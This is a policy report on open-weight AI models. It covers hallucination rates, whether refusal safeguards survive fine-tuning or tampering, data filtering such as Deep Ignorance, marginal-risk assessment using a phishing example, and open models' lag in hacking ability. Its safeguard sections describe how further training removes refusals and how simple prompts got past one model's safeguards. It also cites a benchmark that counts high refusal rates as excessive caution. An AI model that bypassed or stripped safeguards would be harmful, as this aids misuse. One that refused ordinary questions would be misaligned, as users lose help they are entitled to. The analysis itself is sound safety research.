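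Models have improved quickly on this test. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the best ones scored only slightly above 0 in November 2025, which means they gave barely more right answers than wrong ones. The top score was 33 by the end of April 2026, and Artificial Analysis later recorded 44 for GPT-6 Astra on the original version. For the new version, the company removed questions that had become too easy, and most models score lower on it than on the original. The rise from 44 on the original version to 67 on the new one therefore probably understates the improvement.

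The test questions are deliberately hard, so Fable's 12% does not measure how often it gets ordinary questions wrong. Chance could move that figure by about a percentage point, and the marking model must also make some mistakes. Contamination, in which a developer trains on the test questions, does not seem to be a problem yet. When the new version came out, 86 models scored almost the same on the published questions as on the secret ones, with an average difference of 0.2 points. A larger gap in future would suggest that developers had trained on the published questions.

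Artificial Analysis has moved partway towards the scoring that Kalai and colleagues recommend. Its overall ranking of models gives 10% weight to accuracy on this test and 5% to avoiding hallucination.

### Summaries of documents

A model needs to recall much less when the user supplies a document. The company Vectara asks models to summarise documents, and a program checks each summary against the original. In 2025 Vectara replaced its first collection with a larger and harder one, to better distinguish between models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

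CodingFleet's *AI Model Hallucination Rates 2026* reports that, as of May 2026, several well-known models produced about one faulty summary in ten. The rate was 9.8% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, 10.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 12.0% for Claude Opus 4.7. If a typical summary contains 20 claims, then at a rate of 10% only about one claim in 200 is unsupported.

Surprisingly, Opus, the largest of the three Anthropic models, did worst. This may be because a model with more knowledge is more likely to add something true that is not in the document, which the checking program would still mark as an error. The program also makes mistakes, so a gap of a point or two between models means little.

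### Open and hosted models on the same tests

The best direct comparison is in Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (30 April 2026), which compares three newly released open-weight models from Chinese companies with the three leading hosted models on the original version of AA-Omniscience. The open models had net scores of 6 (Moonshot's Kimi K2.6), 4 (Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro) and −10 (DeepSeek V4 Pro). The hosted models scored 20 (GPT-5.5), 26 (Claude Opus 4.7) and 33 (Gemini 3.1 Pro), so the weakest of them was 14 points ahead of the strongest open model.

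Three of the six models also appear in the May snapshot of Vectara's test, and there the difference disappears:

| Model | Access | Recall: right minus wrong, April 2026 | Summaries with an unsupported claim, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Hosted | 33 | 10.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Hosted | 26 | 12.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | Open-weight | 6 | 10.8% |

GLM-5, an open-weight model from Zhipu, had a rate of 10.1% in the same snapshot. On this evidence, a business that wants a model to summarise its own documents has no reason to expect more errors from an open one. A person who asks a model questions without giving it a document or access to search would have been clearly better off with a hosted model in spring 2026.

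The gap must come from differences between the companies that publish their models' weights and those that don't, such as how much they spend on training, what data they use and how they teach a model to abstain. Publishing the weights can't cause the gap, because it doesn't change the weights or the model's answers.

Part of the gap between open and hosted models is a delay. In mid-November 2025 the best hosted models had net scores slightly above 0. The open models Kimi K2.6 and MiMo V2.5 Pro reached 6 and 4 in late April 2026, about five months later. AISI estimated a similar lag of four to seven months for hacking skills.

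The developer's choices also matter. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion weights and Kimi K2.6 has 1 trillion, but DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 16 points lower, and Artificial Analysis noted that it hallucinated significantly more than the other open models. HKU Business School's *A New In-Depth Report of AI Large Language Models* also found DeepSeek's models relatively weak at controlling hallucination, behind the GPT-5 and Claude families. These findings are about one company and shouldn't be extended to every open model.

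*KGHaluBench*, an academic test from February 2026, also found that smaller open-weight models can differ widely in how often they state falsehoods. It asks about people, places and other entities in a large database of linked facts. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Google's Gemma-2-9B, which are similar in size, each described 38.8% of the entities correctly, but Llama hallucinated on 30.0% of them and Gemma on 58.7%. Llama declined to answer about 31% of the time, while Gemma did so less than 3% of the time.

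On this test, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20B declined 56% of the questions, similar to the 50% declined by the company's hosted GPT-5-Mini. Anthropic's hosted Claude Sonnet 4 declined 49%. *KGHaluBench* treats this as excessive caution and recommends that a model that can't answer should at least tell the user where to find reliable information.

### Size, search and changes to the weights

People who compare open models with hosted ones are often comparing a small model on a laptop with a large one in a data centre. Size strongly affects how much a model knows. In November 2025, xAI's Grok 4 had the highest accuracy on the AA-Omniscience benchmark. Artificial Analysis thought this might be due to the model's size, reported to be 3 trillion weights. Larger open models also knew more than smaller ones.

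They were not always more reliable, however. On the original version of the test, the lowest hallucination rate was 1%, achieved by MiniCPM5-1B, whose name indicates about 1 billion weights. On the current version, another tiny model, LFM3-1.7B, is third with 8%. Kalai and colleagues explain how this can happen using the example of a question asked in Māori. A small model that knows no Māori can simply reply that it does not know, while a model that knows some has the harder task of judging how far to trust its own answer. A tiny model can therefore state very few falsehoods and still be nearly useless as a reference work.

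A model that can look up a birthday does not need to remember it. *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*, a Hacks/Hackers article about Google's FACTS test, reports that search tools help. It also notes that Google wrote the test and that Google's own model came first. Models were right less than half the time on tasks involving images, and web search can't always fix those errors.

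A company that sells a chatbot usually includes search software, but someone who downloads a model has to add it. A downloaded model without search may therefore make more errors than the same model on a host's website. This puts inexperienced users at a disadvantage, but they can fix it by connecting a search tool or choosing a host that provides one.

Search does not remove all errors. Legal research products commonly retrieve court decisions from a database and have a model write an answer based on them. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, who tested leading products of this kind and found hallucination rates of 17% to 33%. The products have presumably improved since, and the researchers' questions may not be typical of what lawyers ask. But a model can still find a real case and describe it wrongly, and a lawyer who checks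 only that the case exists will miss the error.

Many people who run large open models on their own machines use compressed copies, in which each weight takes up less memory. Compression alters the weights slightly, so a compressed copy may make more mistakes than the original. Published scores are little help in judging this effect, because Artificial Analysis generally tests models through providers' APIs, not as compressed copies on private machines.

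The other change is fine-tuning, which can raise or lower the error rate, as it did in Miao and Kearns's experiments. A hospital that adapts an open model to its own records therefore needs to test the adapted version, because the original model's score may no longer apply.

### Answers about the news

Tests with fixed questions leave out much of what happens when people use chatbots. The largest study of chatbots' answers about the news is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the European Broadcasting Union (an alliance of public broadcasters) carried out with the BBC. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity about current affairs in 14 languages and judged the answers.

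The EBU (2025) found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. In 31%, the problem concerned sources, such as missing or misleading attribution. Major accuracy problems appeared in 20% of answers. This is the figure closest to a hallucination rate, but it includes outdated information as well as invented details. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, more than twice the rate of any of the others, mainly because of poor sourcing.

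The EBU and BBC also reported some improvement since an earlier BBC study. The broadcasters have a stake in the findings because chatbots compete with them for audiences, but professional journalists are well placed to judge whether an answer misrepresents a news story. The study doesn't show how many readers believed the errors or acted on them.

These results are from 2025, and the models have changed a lot since. The EBU was still quoting them at a United Nations meeting in Geneva in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). By then 10% of the people in the Reuters Institute's yearly survey were using chatbots for news, compared with 7% of online news consumers a year earlier.

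Two newer tests are more encouraging, though both are narrower. NPR, the American public radio network, and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested chatbots and search engines with questions based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Huo (2026) reports in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines in guarding against foreign* that the chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than the search engines to pass them on uncritically. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse. Well-known propaganda is a fairly easy case because fact-checkers have often already written about it, so a chatbot that handles it well may still invent details about more obscure subjects, such as a local planning dispute.

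The British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its staff marked repeated answers to 22 of the questions by hand. The questions ranged from simple facts to voter identification and support for asylum seekers. Many answers were accurate, and none repeated the main falsehoods that circulate about the more sensitive subjects.

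The chatbots presented old figures as current, and gave a rule that applies in one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied in all four nations. These mistakes are less dramatic than invented facts, but the second could lead someone to miss a payment or turn up to vote without the right document. Full Fact asked only 22 questions, so it can identify types of mistake but can't give a reliable overall rate. Because it repeated the questions daily, it also found that the same question can get a right answer one day and a wrong one the next, which a single test would miss.

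### Invented cases in court

Court records are unusual because they contain false outputs that somebody relied on. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, began collecting these records in April 2025. In the best-known case, *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers paid a $5,000 penalty in 2023 after their filing cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the court asked for copies, they supplied texts that ChatGPT had also made up.

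*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) gives the latest count, 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* generally includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone relied on hallucinated material, not if the other side merely alleged it. Invented citations are the most common problem. Social Science Space's *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (2026), which analyzes incidents up to December 2025, also found many misrepresented precedents and false quotations.

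The numbers grew explosively in 2025 but have fallen during 2026:

| Quarter of 2026 | Cases |
|---|---|
| First | 462 |
| Second | 435 |
| Third | 376 |
| Fourth, up to late November | 117 |

At the fourth quarter's pace, the three-month total would be about 200. The final count will probably be higher, because Charlotin finds some decisions long after courts issue them. He attributes the decline largely to better models and tools. Improved test scores make that plausible, but lawyers may also have become more careful, or judges may have stopped remarking on every instance. The newspaper *Texas Lawyer* suggested in November that subtler errors may be replacing fake citations. Those are harder for courts to spot, so they could increase without appearing in the count.

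Charlotin himself does not think hallucinations are a major problem for the courts, given how few cases he has found. His count of 2,334 cases doesn't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings people prepared with AI. Even if every case is genuine, they might be a tiny share of AI-assisted filings, or there might be many more that nobody has found.

The database also contains little information about which models are responsible. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, analysed the entries as they stood in October 2026. People without a lawyer accounted for 885 of the 1,492 American cases, and lawyers were involved in 587. In 466 of those 587, the entry described the tool only as "implied" or "unidentified". ChatGPT was the tool named most often, in about 57 cases. Between 30 and 40 entries named products made for lawyers, which agrees with the tests of legal research tools.

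ChatGPT has a very large number of users, and even a model with a low error rate will appear often in such a list if enough people use it. The number of cases therefore does not show that ChatGPT is less accurate than other models, or that models linked to fewer cases are safer.

### What this means for releasing weights

None of these tests and studies measures whether publishing a model's weights raises or lowers the harm from false outputs. The benchmarks compare models that differ in much more than whether their weights are public. The news studies tested chatbots that companies run on their own servers. Most records of the court cases don't include the name of the tool used.

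A proper study would follow the same model in its hosted and downloaded forms. Researchers could, for example, compare the errors people make when using the host's version, including its search tool and latest corrections, to those similar people make when using downloaded copies. They would also have to find out what those people would have used otherwise, which could decide the result, as an example with invented numbers shows.

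Suppose an open model answers 20% of its users' questions wrongly, the best hosted model would answer 12% wrongly, and people with no AI model would get 30% wrong. Per 100 questions, people who use the open model then get 8 more wrong answers if they would otherwise have used the hosted model, and 10 fewer if they would have used no model. If everyone asks the same number of questions, releasing the open model increases total errors only when more than 10/18 (about 56%) of its users would otherwise have used the hosted one.

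Some firms are likely to switch to open models to save money. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis found that the three leading open models cost between one-sixth and one-half as much as hosted models of comparable general ability. Firms that switch may get more false answers to factual questions, at least if they give the model no documents or search tool. But lower prices also let people use models when they could not have afforded hosted ones and might otherwise have no help at all.

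Supporters of open release can cite research on correcting errors, such as the abstention training in *Honesty over Accuracy*, which used an open-weight model. That shows open weights are useful to researchers, but not that users of open models now read fewer falsehoods. Those who favour withholding weights also lack evidence about the effects of old copies. Some clinics and businesses can reasonably be expected to keep using versions with known errors, but nobody has counted how many do or what harm has followed.

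The evidence on this point does not strongly support either side. A developer deciding whether to publish a model could reduce some of the uncertainty at little expense by testing compressed copies and copies without search before release, and publishing the error rates with the weights. Courts could also help by asking people who file invented citations which model they used and whether they ran it themselves.

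## Whether safeguards can hold in a model anyone can modify

Anyone who downloads a model's published weights can change which requests it refuses, though publishing the weights does not itself change the model's answers to factual questions. Developers have therefore looked for safeguards that would keep working in copies they no longer control. They have made some progress in guarding against dangerous uses of biology and much less in guarding against hacking.

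### Knowledge that serves both sides

Most knowledge that helps criminals also helps people in legitimate jobs. Security engineers have to know how intruders break into networks to keep them out, chemists need to know which compounds are toxic, and fraud investigators have to recognise the stories scammers tell. Researchers call such knowledge dual-use. A model without it would be little help to these people.

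The wording of a request rarely shows its purpose. To decide how urgently to repair a flaw, a server's owner may ask whether it would let an outsider take control, and a thief might ask the same question in the same words.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) shows how much a model's refusals can depend on wording. When CAISI sent Zhipu's open model 30 hacking requests that clearly stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose, the model refused most of them. It never refused the ten ExploitBench tasks CAISI also gave it, which involve building attacks but were not worded as crimes.

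Refusing all such tasks would deny help to honest users. Suppose 1,000 people ask for help of this kind and 10 of them are criminals. If the requests look alike, a model that refuses them all turns away 99 honest users for every criminal. A host can do better by reserving such help for vetted customers. Anthropic does this with Mythos, which Baptista and Chen describe as a version of Claude Fable 5 without its cybersecurity safeguards.

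### What survives a download

A model that refuses to explain how a poison works has usually learned how it works during pre-training, and the information remains in its weights. Post-training only adds the refusal, so anyone who downloads the model can train it to stop refusing without teaching it any chemistry.

Removing a model's safeguards takes far less work than training a model. Tse and colleagues report that a small number of harmful examples can undo safety training. They also cite evidence that removing safeguards makes a bigger difference in larger models, which can do more harm when they don't refuse. Most users don't need to remove the safeguards themselves, because others share modified copies. In a late 2025 talk, *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper put the number of publicly shared models without safeguards at about 7,000.

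Owners can also weaken a model's refusals by accident. Tse and colleagues note that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data sometimes does this, so a business that adapts a model can't assume the original safeguards still work.

CAISI distinguishes safeguards in the model from those in the system around it. They fare differently when someone downloads the weights:

| Safeguard | Where it operates | In a private copy |
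|---|---|---|
| Filters on requests and answers | Software around the model | The owner can leave them out |
| Monitoring and account bans | The host's servers | Absent |
| Refusals | The weights | Present, but further training can remove them |
| Ignorance of a dangerous subject | The weights | Present until the owner supplies the knowledge |

GLM-5.2 resisted publicly known trick prompts moderately well. But CAISI warns that "safeguards for open-weight models can be circumvented when self-hosted," however well they resist prompts. It therefore treats its results as a lower bound on how easily people can misuse the model.

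A company that hosts an open model for customers can still run filters around it, and some developers publish a filter along with the weights. Tse and colleagues think these filters help honest businesses prevent accidents and may deter unskilled criminals.

### Training meant to resist tampering

Researchers have tried to make the safeguards in the weights harder to remove. Some simulate tampering during training and adjust the model until the tampering stops working. Others use "unlearning", which trains a finished model to lose particular knowledge.

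Defences of both kinds have usually failed when other researchers tested them. One measure of their strength is how many steps of further training they withstand. Each step adjusts the weights slightly after the model processes a batch of examples. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), inventors often report that their defences resist thousands of steps or more, but in tests by other teams the best last only several hundred. One likely reason is that each inventor trains the model against a narrow range of tampering, while an attacker can choose any method. Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

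Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, put 21 open-weight models, five of them with extra defences, through the same nine kinds of tampering. Under at least one kind, every model became much more likely to answer harmful requests while losing no more than a tenth of its score on a test of general ability. Some tampering that lowered the score further produced models that complied with everything, but they might have been of little use to a criminal because they had become less capable.

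Unlearning is also difficult because a model's knowledge of a subject is not stored in one place. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey of these methods, concludes that none of them makes a model equivalent to one never trained on the material. Tse and colleagues add that unlearning tends to hide knowledge instead of removing it, and that further training on as few as ten unrelated examples has defeated leading methods.

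Stronger unlearning can also damage useful knowledge. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that harmful and harmless tasks share vocabulary and patterns of reasoning, so changes aimed at a dangerous subject also affect what the model knows about related, legitimate science.

Casper and colleagues suggest that tamper-resistant training might work better if developers ran it for much longer, or during pre-training. They also say there may be a fundamental limit to what later training can remove from a model. Since enough further training can undo any safeguards, they think the realistic aim is to make undoing them burdensome.

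### Deep Ignorance

Another approach is never to teach the model the dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this with models that they trained from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens, the words and fragments of words in which models process text. One model trained on all the text. For the others, the researchers removed documents about dual-use biology in these steps:

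1. They used a language model to list key terms from 24,453 documents on biology that is related to weapons.
2. Software searched every training document for those terms and flagged any that contained at least two.
3. The strict version of the filter discarded every flagged document, which was 8.42% of those in the main stage of training and 9.36% in a shorter final stage.
4. A milder version used a small classifier to check the flagged documents in the final stage, and discarded 4.96% of that stage's documents.

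The two-step filter with the classifier used less than 1% of the computing power that went into training.

The researchers then tested the models on questions about virology and laboratory methods that are related to biological weapons but harmless in themselves. The standard multiple-choice test was a poor measure, because always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model never saw the options side by side, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it.

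Filtering did not noticeably harm the models' other abilities. The researchers tested the models on 53 subjects outside biology, and on common sense and reading comprehension. They caution that discarding so much text may have effects that standard tests miss.

To test how long the filtered models would remain ignorant, the researchers trained them on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The models resisted relearning it for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models with the best defences added after pre-training. Further training on ordinary encyclopedia articles quickly undid those defences but did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

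Ten thousand steps is still not much work for a determined attacker. The 305 million tokens are about 1/1,800 of the models' original training data, and each test took about 17 hours on two advanced chips. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run a hundred steps could probably run thousands.

Casper and colleagues think finding suitable text may be a bigger obstacle for attackers. The dataset and questions they used had cost other researchers more than $200,000 to make, and these cover only harmless material. Dangerous text would be harder to collect and would require expert help. They are unsure whether this would hold attackers back. If it does, filtering would protect best against novices, since someone with the expertise to assemble the material needs the model less.

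The main weakness of filtering is that a model can use information in its prompt that it never learned in training. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers. When the prompt included the relevant summary, the filtered models answered well. A model with a search tool might find such text by itself.

Combining filtering with one of the later defences stopped the models from using the supplied text, but no combination held when the researchers both trained the model further and gave it the text. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right paper may not need a model to read it. But human experts search better than novices, and Casper and colleagues know of no test of whether a large model that lacks knowledge of a subject is also worse at searching for information about it.

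The team also tried teaching the models false biology. This did not work better than filtering alone, and it often raised their scores on the dangerous subjects.

### Larger models

The *Deep Ignorance* models were small and fairly weak. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many weights. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) give some reason to expect that filtering works better as models grow. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights and tried to remove medical knowledge, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while keeping knowledge of biology. They tried removing individual tokens as well as whole documents.

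Filtering had a larger effect on larger models. The largest model trained with token filtering predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. With whole documents removed instead, the fraction was about 1/30. On two sets of medical exam questions, the token-filtered model scored roughly at chance, but it did not do noticeably worse in other subjects, including biology.

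The factor of 7,000 measures how little medicine a model learns from filtered text, not how much harder it would be to teach the model medicine afterwards. When Rathi and Radford tested such later training, filtering was about ten times more robust than a leading unlearning method, similar to the advantage in *Deep Ignorance*.

Results with commercial models are less consistent. Casper and colleagues note that OpenAI found one form of filtering ineffective in gpt-oss. Developers rarely disclose how much text they removed or how they chose it, so outsiders can't easily tell why filtering worked in one case and failed in another.

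Some developers of biological models, which work with DNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary text, already rely on filtering their training data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) gives two examples. Evo 2 was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants, and ESM3-open was trained without a large set of viral proteins. Findings about models of ordinary text may not apply to biological models, so the study trained protein models of several sizes and measured how much computing power it takes to restore the missing ability.

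### Hacking and fraud

Filtering seems much less promising for computer intrusion. Bengio and colleagues observe that it works better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrow behaviours. A developer can leave a large part of virology out of the training data and still have a good general assistant. Hacking, however, falls within programming, which is one of the most valuable uses of these models.

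Biology and hacking also involve different kinds of knowledge. Thinking Machines argues that much of biology consists of specific experimental findings, such as which reagents and conditions work, that a model learns from particular documents and can't easily deduce. The company accepts that a capable model might still deduce some of what the filter removed. Hacking depends more on reasoning about how a program behaves, and training a model to write or repair code also trains that reasoning.

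According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic did not train Mythos on security tasks, and the model's hacking skill came from training in coding, reasoning and working autonomously. Removing every document about hacking from the pre-training text would have left that training in place, so it might not have prevented the skill.

A model can also learn to hack after pre-training. GLM-5.3's improvement over GLM-5.2 came from post-training, which included hacking practice, Axios reported. Filtering the pre-training text can't prevent this. Leaving out the practice would probably make a model worse at hacking, but Mythos became good at it without such practice. Someone with enough money who obtained the model could also add the practice later.

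*Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) describes a method that greatly lowered a model's score on questions about hazardous computer security, with little effect on its general knowledge or its ability to write code. Some specialised knowledge may therefore be separable from ordinary programming. But a model that scores poorly on such questions might still find a flaw by reading the code. An unlearning method also has to withstand tampering before it can protect an open model. Casper and colleagues list the separation of offensive from defensive security skills as an open question.

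Filtering probably works even less well against fraud. A phishing email is a persuasive letter with a false claim in it, so a model that can write a convincing business letter already has most of the skill needed to write one.

Attempts to filter out bad behaviour rather than knowledge have also gone badly. O'Brien and colleagues discuss studies in which models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to trick into harmful answers. One explanation is that a model needs some familiarity with harmful requests to recognise and refuse them. For medicine, however, Rathi and Radford found that filtered models learned to refuse more reliably than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works when the harm requires precise facts found in a small number of documents. Toxic language and most scams don't require such facts.

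### Problems still open

Casper and colleagues list 16 unsolved technical problems in managing the risks of open-weight models. Several of those not yet discussed here concern testing. Researchers have not agreed on which kinds of tampering a test must include, and trying them all takes too many resources. Nobody has a practical way to check the thousands of modified models that people share.

Other problems concern ways of giving people part of a model before a full release:

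- A developer could keep part of the model on its own servers and publish the rest. This slows the model down, and attackers might be able to reconstruct the missing part.
- The model could run only on approved hardware, but the chips would have to be specialised and secure, which many users could not afford.
- The developer could encrypt the model and control the requests it accepts. Existing methods can handle only tens of millions of weights, far fewer than any leading model has.

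None of these would be an open-weight release in the usual sense, since users could not run the whole model independently. Tse and colleagues describe a more recent idea of confining dangerous abilities to a separate part of the network during pre-training and leaving that part out of the published version. Researchers have shown this only on a small scale.

Tracing copies is also difficult. A developer can put an identifying mark in the weights, but current marks can become undetectable after common changes such as compression or fine-tuning. In simple cases, researchers can work out which model another was derived from, but doing this for a whole download site would take millions of comparisons.

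Casper and colleagues say companies have little commercial reason to work on these problems. They examined the documentation of ten widely downloaded language models released in 2025. The developers of six mentioned choosing training data with safety in mind, and only those of gpt-oss reported testing their model under tampering. None mentioned tamper-resistant training, staged release or ways of tracing copies, though they may have done some of this without reporting it. Since then, Thinking Machines has published the results of tampering tests on Inkling, and Zhipu has released GLM-5.3 in stages.

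## How much an open model adds to what criminals can already do

The marginal risk of releasing a model openly depends on what criminals can already do with search engines, hacking tools, hosted chatbots and older open models. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues set out a way to assess this risk.

They were responding partly to studies that measured only what information a model can provide. One had found that open models can give accurate information about viruses that could cause a pandemic. The same information is on the public internet, so the finding doesn't show that open models make an attack more likely.

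### Six steps, with phishing as the example

The method draws on computer security and covers one type of crime at a time. The following example applies its six steps to phishing, with an invented gang and invented numbers.

1. Describe the threat, including who the criminals are and what resources they have. A small gang emails office workers to obtain their passwords.
2. Estimate the existing risk without open models. The gang writes its emails by hand and sends 1,000 a month.
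3. Take account of existing defences. Email filters can catch phishing whether a person or a machine wrote it. They stop 90% of the gang's messages, and 2% of the 100 people who receive one give up their password. That makes 2 victims a month.
4. Look for evidence of what an open model adds. With a model's help, the gang sends 3,000 emails a month and fools 3% of the people who receive them. The filters still stop 90%, so 300 emails arrive and there are 9 victims. The marginal risk is 7 victims a month.
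5. Ask how easily defenders could respond. If better filters stopped 97% of the emails, only 90 would arrive and there would be about 3 victims, so most of the increase would disappear.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties. The estimate assumes that the gang can use every password it steals. If it has time to exploit only 4 a month, the model adds 2 usable passwords instead of 7.

Much of the disagreement is about assumptions like the last one. If a crime has a slow stage that a language model can't speed up, faster writing makes little difference. Saxe doubts that this reasoning will hold for AI agents, arguing that no single task is holding back most of the criminal economy and that agents running on private machines could help with many tasks at once. If so, an analysis of email writing alone would miss most of the effect.

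Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that security researchers were concerned about GLM-5.2 because it made automated and personalised attacks cheaper. Lower costs make more attacks likely, but they don't show how many more people will become victims.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against their six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. The study on targeted phishing identified the threat but did not cover existing defences or give evidence of marginal risk. The danger described in an incomplete study may be real, but the study alone can't show that open models increase it.

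They also assessed two crimes themselves and reached opposite conclusions. They found that open image generators add considerably to the risk of people making sexual images of others without their consent. People had long faked such pictures with Photoshop, but once somebody fine-tunes an open model to depict a particular person, users with no special skill can make more. Many of these models run on a phone or laptop, so nobody can withdraw them.

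In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low. Free tools for such searches already existed, and the researchers knew of no evidence that criminals had succeeded in using open models for them. Open models have since become far better at hacking.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the framework isn't enough to decide whether to release a model, because it doesn't weigh the marginal risk against the benefits. It also leaves out dangers that nobody has thought of yet.

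### The dispute over the baseline

The gang's 7 extra victims come from comparing the open model with writing by hand. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University, mentions two possible baselines, closed models and older technologies. A third is the best open model that people can already download. With more invented numbers for the same gang, each baseline gives a different answer:

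| What the gang would otherwise use | Victims a month without the new model | Victims a month with it | Marginal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2 | 9 | 7 |
| A hosted chatbot with safeguards | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| The best earlier open model | 8 | 9 | 1 |

A developer deciding whether to publish has good reason to use the last row, because the earlier open model will stay available either way and the decision affects only one victim a month. Thinking Machines mainly used this comparison when it assessed Inkling. People worried about the overall trend prefer the first row because it includes the harm earlier releases have already done.

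The middle row depends on how well hosts' safeguards work, which Kapoor and colleagues say assessors shouldn't take for granted. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions much more often and in more detail than American hosted models, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct.

Fasano and colleagues made a similar comparison for hacking. The simple techniques that usually got past GLM-5.3's safeguards failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic was testing its own product against a competitor's, but the result is consistent with CAISI's. A criminal may therefore gain more from an open model than its capabilities alone would suggest, because the slightly more capable hosted model refuses to help.

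Tse and colleagues say that most evaluations still don't systematically compare open models with existing tools and closed models. Zhang adds that such comparisons can mislead, because it is often hard to establish a shared baseline.

### How small increases add up

Comparing each model with the one before can hide a large total increase. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there are 100 serious computer break-ins a year without open models. Developers consider a release acceptable if it raises the number by less than 20% compared with the previous release, and each of five releases raises it by 15%:

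| Latest release | Break-ins a year | Increase over previous release | Increase over the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | – | – |
| First | 115 | 15% | 15% |
| Second | 132 | 15% | 32% |
| Third | 152 | 15% | 52% |
| Fourth | 175 | 15% | 75% |
| Fifth | 201 | 15% | 101% |

Every release passes the test, but the number of break-ins doubles. Tse and colleagues warn about this effect and recommend that developers regularly review whether the cumulative trend should change the threshold for release.

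The usual reply is that refusing the fifth release would achieve little once the fourth is public. Each year, refusal would prevent 26 break-ins, but the 75 that the first four releases added would continue. If another developer published an equivalent model four months later, refusal would prevent only about 9 in total (26 × 4/12).

The reply is correct about the fifth developer's choice, but it doesn't justify ignoring the total. A government needs the total to decide how much to spend on defence and whether to seek rules that apply to all developers. For example, a limit of 50% above the starting level would have blocked the third release. Such a limit works only if it covers every capable developer and begins early, and people would have to agree on the starting level. It could allow more releases as better defences reduce the number of break-ins.

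### How far open models are behind

The lag between closed and open models is the time defenders have to prepare. In July 2026, AISI estimated that this lag was four to seven months in hacking. It looked for closed models that performed about as well as a new open model and counted the months between their release dates.

The two ends of the range come from different tests. One test used 70 short tasks at four levels of difficulty, from tasks a technically trained novice could do to tasks that need at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months before it.

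The other test measured whether models could carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network without human help. AISI estimated that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. Averaged over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. It matched the newer Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI gives this test less weight because AISI has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. Its figure of six to ten months for most of 2025 came from similar internal tests.

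AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it didn't adjust its setup to get the best from them. The open models were also cheaper. On tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 a task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. With $1,000, someone could pay for 80 such tasks with Opus 4.5 or about 3,600 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so even a less capable model can be attractive to a criminal who can pay for many failed attempts.

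CAISI combines many tests into a single score with item response theory, a method that examiners use to compare students. Each model i has an ability θᵢ, and each task j has a difficulty δⱼ. The chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

A computer program finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving the task. CAISI scales the scores so that each 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten, so a model 400 points above the task's difficulty has a 91% chance. GLM-5.2's hacking score was similar to that of Opus 4.6, a lag of four months.

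The research institute Epoch AI has its own index of hacking ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. The forum post *how far do open weights trail the frontier* explains how to calculate a lag from Epoch's general index, which also uses item response theory. The lag is the horizontal distance between two lines, one showing the best open score over time and the other the best closed score.

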